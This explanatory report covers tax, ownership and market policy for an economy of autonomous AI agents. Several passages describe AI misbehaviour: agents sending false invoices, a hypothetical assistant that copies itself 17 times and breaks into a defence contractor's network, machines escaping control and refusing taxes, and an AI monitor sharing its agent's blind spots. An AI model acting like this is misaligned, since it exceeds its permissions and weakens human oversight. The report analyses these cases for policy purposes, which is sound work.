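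Labour's share of income can fall without AI replacing anyone. It was already falling long before today's AI, and it falls whenever profits rise faster than pay. It can also fall because gross income includes the money that covers wear and tear on equipment. For example, if employees receive 50 out of a total income of 100 and new data centres add 1 to the total just to cover their own depreciation, the employees' share drops to 49.5 percent even though nobody's pay or net profit has changed. The measure also leaves out most of what self-employed people earn.

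Consumer spending was 68 percent of US GDP in 2025, the same as in 2018, which suggests that lower pay had not yet weakened the link between production and human spending. However, neither figure covers the latest fall in labour's share. Agents have also continued to serve human purposes, except when they sent false invoices or bought a second snowboard, because people still fund them and can shut them down. It is harder to judge from this evidence whether people's material needs are being met, since neither total spending nor average pay shows who is going without.

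## Taxes, ownership rules and market rules for machine agents

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). If machines took over most work, that revenue would shrink while more people needed support.

In a longer paper, *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026), the same two economists divide the change into two stages. In the first, human work loses most of its value, but people still consume most of what the economy makes. In the second, autonomous systems absorb much of the output for their own purposes, so production separates from human spending and possibly from human purposes.

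### From wages to consumption

A tax on wages can raise only so much, because people work less when it takes more of their pay. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the maximum as a share of output:

maximum revenue = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, wage taxes can raise up to 46 percent of output when labour's share is 60 percent, but less than 5 percent when that share is 5 percent.

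Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax consumption instead. A 25 percent sales tax takes a fifth of whatever people spend, whether the money came from wages or savings. It has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 percent tax on everything people already own. Unlike a tax on the return to savings, it does not penalise people for delaying their spending, since the rate is the same whenever they spend. To replace all its present taxes, the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent.

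In an economy without wages, such a tax could also redistribute a great deal. Suppose the government shares the revenue equally. With a 100 percent tax, someone who could otherwise have afforded ten times the average consumption gets 5.5 times the average, and someone with no wealth gets half of it. With a 900 percent tax, these two people get 1.9 and 0.9 times the average. In theory, the government could raise the rate until everyone consumed the same amount, without discouraging investment.

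Evasion would stop it well before that. People would also avoid the tax by making things themselves. A family that owned a cooking robot, for example, would pay tax on the robot and the ingredients but not on the cooking, whereas restaurant customers would pay tax on all three. Today governments tax most goods at similar rates, partly for simplicity. Korinek and Lockwood expect varying the rates to become more worthwhile, with higher rates on things that are hard to hide, such as digital services.

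A consumption tax can only redistribute output that already goes to people. If machines absorbed 90 of every 100 units of output, even a very high tax rate would redistribute only the other 10. A value-added tax (VAT), the usual form of consumption tax outside the United States, refunds the tax businesses pay on their inputs. An AI company that bought electricity to pursue its own goals would probably get this refund, because tax officials, like statisticians, would treat the electricity as a business input.

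### Harvesting machine capital

In the second stage, governments would have to tax the machines' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where cutting more now gives people more to use but slows the tree's growth.

In their model, one AI owns all the capital, K. Over a year, each unit of capital turns into A units, including whatever has not worn out. The AI spends d units of this on its own goals, and the government takes a share τ of the rest for people to consume:

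- human consumption: τ(A − d)K
- next year's capital: (1 − τ)(A − d)K

People's patience is β, meaning that they give next year's satisfaction β times the weight of this year's. The AI's patience, γ, is defined the same way. With the preferences that Korinek and Lockwood assume, the AI always spends a fraction 1 − γ of its resources on its goals, whatever the tax, so each unit of capital leaves γA units to tax or reinvest.

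The best tax follows in three steps:

1. After t years, human consumption is proportional to τ(1 − τ)^t, because each year's tax leaves less capital to grow.
2. Satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption. Adding up all future years, with later ones counting for less, the government maximises ln τ + [β/(1 − β)] × ln(1 − τ).
3. At the maximum, a slightly higher tax gains as much now as it loses later, so 1/τ = [β/(1 − β)] / (1 − τ). This simplifies to τ = 1 − β.

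If β is 0.96, people discount the future by 4 percent a year and the best tax is 4 percent. The table shows human consumption when the AI starts with 100 units of capital and each unit leaves 1.2 to tax or reinvest:

| Tax rate | Best for people who discount by | First year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% a year | 1.2 | 7 | 211 |
| 4% | 4% a year | 4.8 | 20 | 335 |
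| 10% | 10% a year | 12 | 26 | 121 |

The 4 percent tax overtakes the 10 percent tax after about 14 years, and the 1 percent tax overtakes the 4 percent tax after about 45 years. Which tax is best depends on how much people care about those later years.

The 4 percent tax applies to everything the AI has left after its own spending, rather than to its profit, so it takes a much larger share of growth. In the example, capital would grow by 20 units in the first year without a tax, and the tax takes 4.8 of them, or 24 percent.

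The simple rule also depends on the logarithm. Korinek and Lockwood give a more general formula, in which σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another:

τ = 1 − β^σ × (γA)^(σ − 1)

If σ is 1, this is the rule above. If σ is 0.5, which they consider more realistic, the best tax in the example rises to about 11 percent. Growth matters in this case because people who will soon be much richer gain more from an extra unit today. If capital grew at 0.59 a year, Binder's estimate before human consumption, the tax would be about 27 percent. The discount rate alone therefore determines the tax only in the special case where σ is 1.

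### Whether machines would pay

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment published with the paper, Matthew Weinzierl (2025) thinks much of this is less radical than it sounds. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and he points out that governments commonly tax dividends, interest and corporate profits even though standard theory advises against it. Such taxes may help people accept the economic system as legitimate, which could matter more than some lost investment.

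That holds as long as people control the machines. Weinzierl asks why machines outside human control would "allow" people to tax them, and doubts that taxation would mean much by then. This is a serious gap in the model, whose AI owns everything yet pays whatever the government demands.

The model shows how doubts about control should affect the tax. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that the machines will permanently stop paying, whatever the tax rate. People should then give next year only 95 percent of its previous weight, and the best tax under the simple rule rises from 4 to about 9 percent. A very patient society that wrongly trusted the machines would lose the most, because it would put off collecting most of the tax and might never receive it.

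### Taxes on robots, computing and tokens

Most proposals for taxing AI would tax something visible, such as robots or tokens (the small pieces of text that language models produce). Korinek and Lockwood judge these proposals by whether they tax what people consume or the equipment that makes it.

Taxes on consumers' use of tokens, digital services or robot cleaners belong to the first stage. Businesses should be exempt, because otherwise the tax builds up along the supply chain. Suppose a translation app spends $5 on tokens for every $10 subscription. A 10 percent tax on both the tokens and the subscription comes to $1.50, or 15 percent of the subscription price. A larger rival that ran its own model would pay only 10 percent, so the tax would favour big companies that run their own models.

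Taxes on owning robots or computing hardware would discourage investment in the first stage. Korinek and Lockwood liken a compute tax to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. However, a robot tax could encourage companies to develop tools that help workers instead of replacing them. This would do little once human work had lost most of its value.

In the second stage, taxes on equipment become more useful, but a tax on chips alone would push machines to hold their wealth in other forms. Taxes on company profits are a better starting point because governments already collect them from legal entities that are not people, but the tax base would need to be wider. If an AI company earned $100 and spent it all on equipment whose cost it could deduct immediately, it would owe no tax on profits despite being $100 richer, while a tax on its capital would still raise some revenue.

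In both stages, governments could tax rents heavily. A rent is income beyond what is needed to get someone to supply something, such as the income from bare land, radio spectrum or a monopoly. Korinek and Lockwood note that taxing rents does not reduce supply. It would also help with the scarcity that endangers people in Korinek's model. If a government taxed away all land rent and shared it equally, people would receive the same income as if they owned all the land.

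### Public funds, guaranteed incomes and reserved property

A later government could repeal any of these taxes, so some proposals would give people a claim on the machines in advance. One is a sovereign wealth fund that would hold shares in AI companies for the public. If AI replaced most workers, the fund would make its largest payments just as wage tax revenue fell. It would earn little if AI had less effect than expected, but the economy would also have changed little. The fund would help keep production tied to human purposes because its payments would support human spending and voters could influence how it used its shares.

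However, the fund's share of ownership would fall if it paid money out while other owners reinvested everything. A fund that owned 10 percent of the AI industry and paid out 4 percent of its value each year would own 5 percent after about 18 years. Its payments might still grow quickly, but it would have less influence over the companies. A 4 percent tax on all machine capital avoids this problem because it applies to new capital as well as old.

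Universal Basic Capital would give the shares to individuals. That would protect them from a government that raided the fund or stopped caring about its citizens, but people who needed money could sell their shares and would then have no claim.

Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises to share exceptional profits widely. The promise is voluntary, so it protects people's spending only if the company keeps its word. The promise might also never take effect. If a company promises to give away half of any annual profit above $1 trillion but spends everything it earns on new data centres, its reported profit might stay below the threshold while its capital grows enormously.

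Guaranteed incomes address material needs more directly. Korinek includes regular subsistence payments among the long-run policies for an economy in which people and machines compete, and notes that technology may make subsistence cheaper. But a fixed cash payment could become too small if machines bid up the price of land or power, and even a generous one gives people no control over production.

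Weinzierl doubts that a large basic income would help societies adjust when most people no longer work. He would rather subsidise work, including tasks that matter to people but earn nothing today. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research that supports tying payments to work only if work has benefits people don't take into account, such as social contact or political stability. Work subsidies also don't help people who cannot work.

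Korinek proposes a "human reservation", which would give people restricted property rights. He does not specify the restriction, but an obvious one would be that people could not sell the reserved property. In his land example, 100 units of land support 100 people without machines. If the law reserved 40 units for people and they farmed that land without machines, it could support 40 people however rich the machines became.

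People would do better if they could lease the land to machines. The economy would then settle at 256 machines producing 320 units. People would collect 64 of those units in rent, enough to support 64 people even if nobody worked. A ban on sales that still allowed leasing would therefore protect people and leave them better off than a ban on both.

Reserving property for humans by law is the most direct protection against losing access to food, housing and energy. It could fail if the law reserved the wrong thing, such as farmland without water, or if nobody could enforce it against machines. It might also protect poor people less than it seems to, because artificially enhanced humans could claim reserved property too. According to the Darden School of Business article, Korinek worries about such humans, as well as machines, taking a growing share of scarce resources.

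### Identifying agents and holding them responsible

A government has to be able to identify an agent before it can tax it or enforce a contract with it. Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity had to be invented for people too. As early as the fourth century BCE, the Qin state in China imposed surnames so that it could tax and conscript its subjects. In Athens, only registered citizens could own land or go to court to enforce a contract. Companies today must register with a state before they can use its courts, but agents have no equivalent.

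*How to Count AIs* uses an imaginary case from 2030 to show why it matters that AI agents can be identified. A man lets his AI assistant improve his internet connection, and it starts 17 copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the change.

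The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which links an agent's actions to a responsible person, from "thick" identity, which tells one agent from another. Registering every agent to a person would provide thin identity. But that person might not be liable if the agent exceeded its real or apparent authority, so courts might also need to penalise the agent itself, which would require thick identity to find the right one.

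*How to Count AIs* proposes placing agents in companies with human owners and a secure digital certificate. A contract or payment would count as the company's only if it carried the certificate. The agent in charge could give other agents limited permissions, and would have a reason to choose them carefully, since the company could lose the computing power it runs on if the agent chose badly. Companies that chose badly would eventually fail, leaving those whose agents worked towards the same goals.

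That should make fines more effective, but the surviving companies would be the ones best at guarding and building up resources, which is the kind of selection Pueyo fears. Their human owners would have to notice if those resources went to the agents' goals instead of the owners'.

Nobody can punish agents for cheating if they can erase their records. But Hadfield and Koh warn that if records last forever, customers may all crowd towards a few agents with long, favourable histories. They also expect that agents in fields such as law or finance may need licences, as lawyers do, and raise the possibility that some agents are too dangerous for any market.

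Some software may have no identifiable owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, worries that people will lose track of programs or deliberately abandon them to avoid tax. Suppose two tax-filing services each make $2 in profit per customer, but only the one with an owner pays a 25 percent tax on it. The ownerless service keeps $2 instead of $1.50, so it can reinvest a third more.

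Fagan would use old property rules to assign owners to such programs. A program on a private server would go to the server's owner. A program on a cloud company's machines would go to the first person who gained access and took control, with a bounty if it was not otherwise worth capturing. The new owner would then have to pay the program's taxes. This approach might encourage people to break into programs that only looked abandoned. It would also not cover Bayern's companies without members, because the company legally owns the software.

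### Limiting how agent markets connect to the human economy

Registration makes agents easier to trace, but registered agents could still cause a market crash together. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped erase about $1 trillion in share value in 15 minutes. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping agents' markets partly separate so that a crisis in them would not spread. The paper calls such a set of markets a sandbox economy and uses "permeability" to mean how much events inside and outside it can affect each other.

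One way to reduce permeability is to give agents their own currency. They could trade in it at high speed, while people supervised its exchange for ordinary money. If it collapsed, bank accounts and wages would be safer than if agents paid one another in dollars. A completely sealed sandbox would be useless, because nobody outside could benefit from the agents' work.

A separate currency for machine agents would protect people from financial trouble but not from competition for resources. Agents that pay each other in tokens still draw on the same power grid as a hospital. Limiting the exchange of tokens for ordinary money could help if it also stopped agents from using tokens to buy land or electricity. The limit would then work rather like Korinek's reservation, since machines could trade freely with each other but could not outbid people for necessities.

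The currency could also make markets fairer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agent the same budget to bid for shared resources such as computing time, so that nobody would prefer another person's bundle of resources to their own. Each user would have to prove that they were a single real person, because otherwise one person could claim thousands of budgets. Equal budgets would not make the agents equally good at bargaining, though. In Anthropic's trial market, people with weaker models got worse prices and did not notice.

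The main obstacle is that no single company or country controls permeability. Each gains by letting its agents trade widely, so Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly connected agent economy to emerge by default. Agents already make payments in digital dollars, which fits this prediction. A government could even ban transactions with unregistered agents, and might enforce the ban with oversight agents, since people could not check millions of trades. But the AI supervisor in Anthropic's shop shared many blind spots with the agent it supervised, so oversight agents would need to differ from the agents they watch.

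### The dispute over property rights for AI

Many of these rules would be simpler if AI systems owned property, because courts could then fine them. *AI rights for human safety* argues that letting AIs own property and make contracts would also protect people. AIs could then get what they want through trade, and they and humans would gain far more from trade than from war, so neither would have a reason to attack. This argument does not depend on whether AIs have feelings.

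*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that AIs have inalienable ownership of their own software and the computing power they need to exist. It predicts that there will be many AIs rather than one, and that if any tried to seize power, the others would join with people to suppress them. The others might do so, but all of these AIs would also share an interest in lower taxes on AI.

However, inalienable ownership of computing power would make fines less effective, because a court could not seize that computing power. Fines would do little to deter an agent that had no other assets left.

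Opponents of AI property ownership worry that AIs would accumulate wealth. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) imagines a man who wants his AI partner to manage his property after his death. The paper argues that lawmakers gave companies property rights so that people could pool their resources, whereas an AI that built up wealth for itself would be a new kind of economic actor whose interests might conflict with human welfare. It urges caution even about letting AIs manage property for others, because in practice the difference between managing property and owning it can quickly disappear.

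Rights can also expand. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that American companies could already own property and sue when the Supreme Court affirmed their right to free speech in 2010. Privately held companies gained a right to religious freedom in 2014. If AIs gained similar rights, they could use their wealth to influence the laws that limited it.

One of the people who wrote *AI rights for human safety* was asked online whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, and replied that it depends partly on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. Cost disease, in which a growing share of spending goes to whatever machines cannot make cheaply, might help people. But the argument about peace is weak at the same point, because if people had nothing to sell that machines would buy, there would be no gains from trade to protect them.

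A tax could limit how much wealth machines accumulate without banning them from owning property. Sharma's theorem implies that people's share of wealth falls if they consume part of theirs while machines reinvest everything. If people consume 3 percent of their own wealth each year, and the government takes 4 percent of the machines' wealth for people to consume, the machines' wealth grows more slowly than people's and the human share rises. Such a tax would make property rights for AI much less dangerous, as long as the government could keep collecting it.

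### What governments have adopted

The AI laws that American states passed in 2025 and 2026 mostly deal with problems other than taxes, ownership and markets for machine agents. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Illinois adopted reporting rules in July for the largest models, which earn more than $500 million a year and take enormous computing power to train. California and New York passed similar laws in late 2025. The rules cover dangers such as help with making weapons or attacking computer systems.

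In October, New York banned companion chatbots from behaving in unsafe ways with children (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The state would sue the developer, and a court could order damages or shut the chatbot down. This follows the first of Hadfield and Koh's two routes, in which a person or company is responsible for what the AI does.

None of these laws taxes machine capital, gives the public a stake in AI companies or requires agents to register. Governments have more of the tools needed for the first stage, since many already collect VAT, sales taxes and taxes on company profits. They would have to change those taxes to tax an AI company that reinvested everything it earned.

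### Tax competition between countries

A country that taxed machine capital would fall behind one that did not. If two countries started with equal amounts and only one taxed it, at 4 percent a year, the other would have twice as much after 17 years, even if no company moved. The difference could matter a great deal if the machines made weapons.

Companies might well move to avoid the tax, because software can run in almost any country with power and chips. Suppose each percentage point of tax also drove 1 percent of the remaining capital abroad every year. Under the simple harvesting rule, a government whose citizens discounted the future by 4 percent would do best to charge only about 2 percent. If all countries reasoned this way, they would all collect less than their citizens wanted. An agreement to charge the same rate would remove the reason to move.

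Consumption taxes are harder to avoid because they depend on where the customer lives. Even so, Korinek and Lockwood want countries to coordinate them, since AI services cross borders easily and a company could pay tax twice or not at all. They suggest that the countries that lead in AI could start this coordination.

A country acting alone has the most freedom to tax things that cannot be moved abroad, such as land and ore deposits. It has less freedom to tax data centres, because their owners can threaten to build the next one in another country. Land and ore deposits are also among the things that people would most need to stop machines from buying up.
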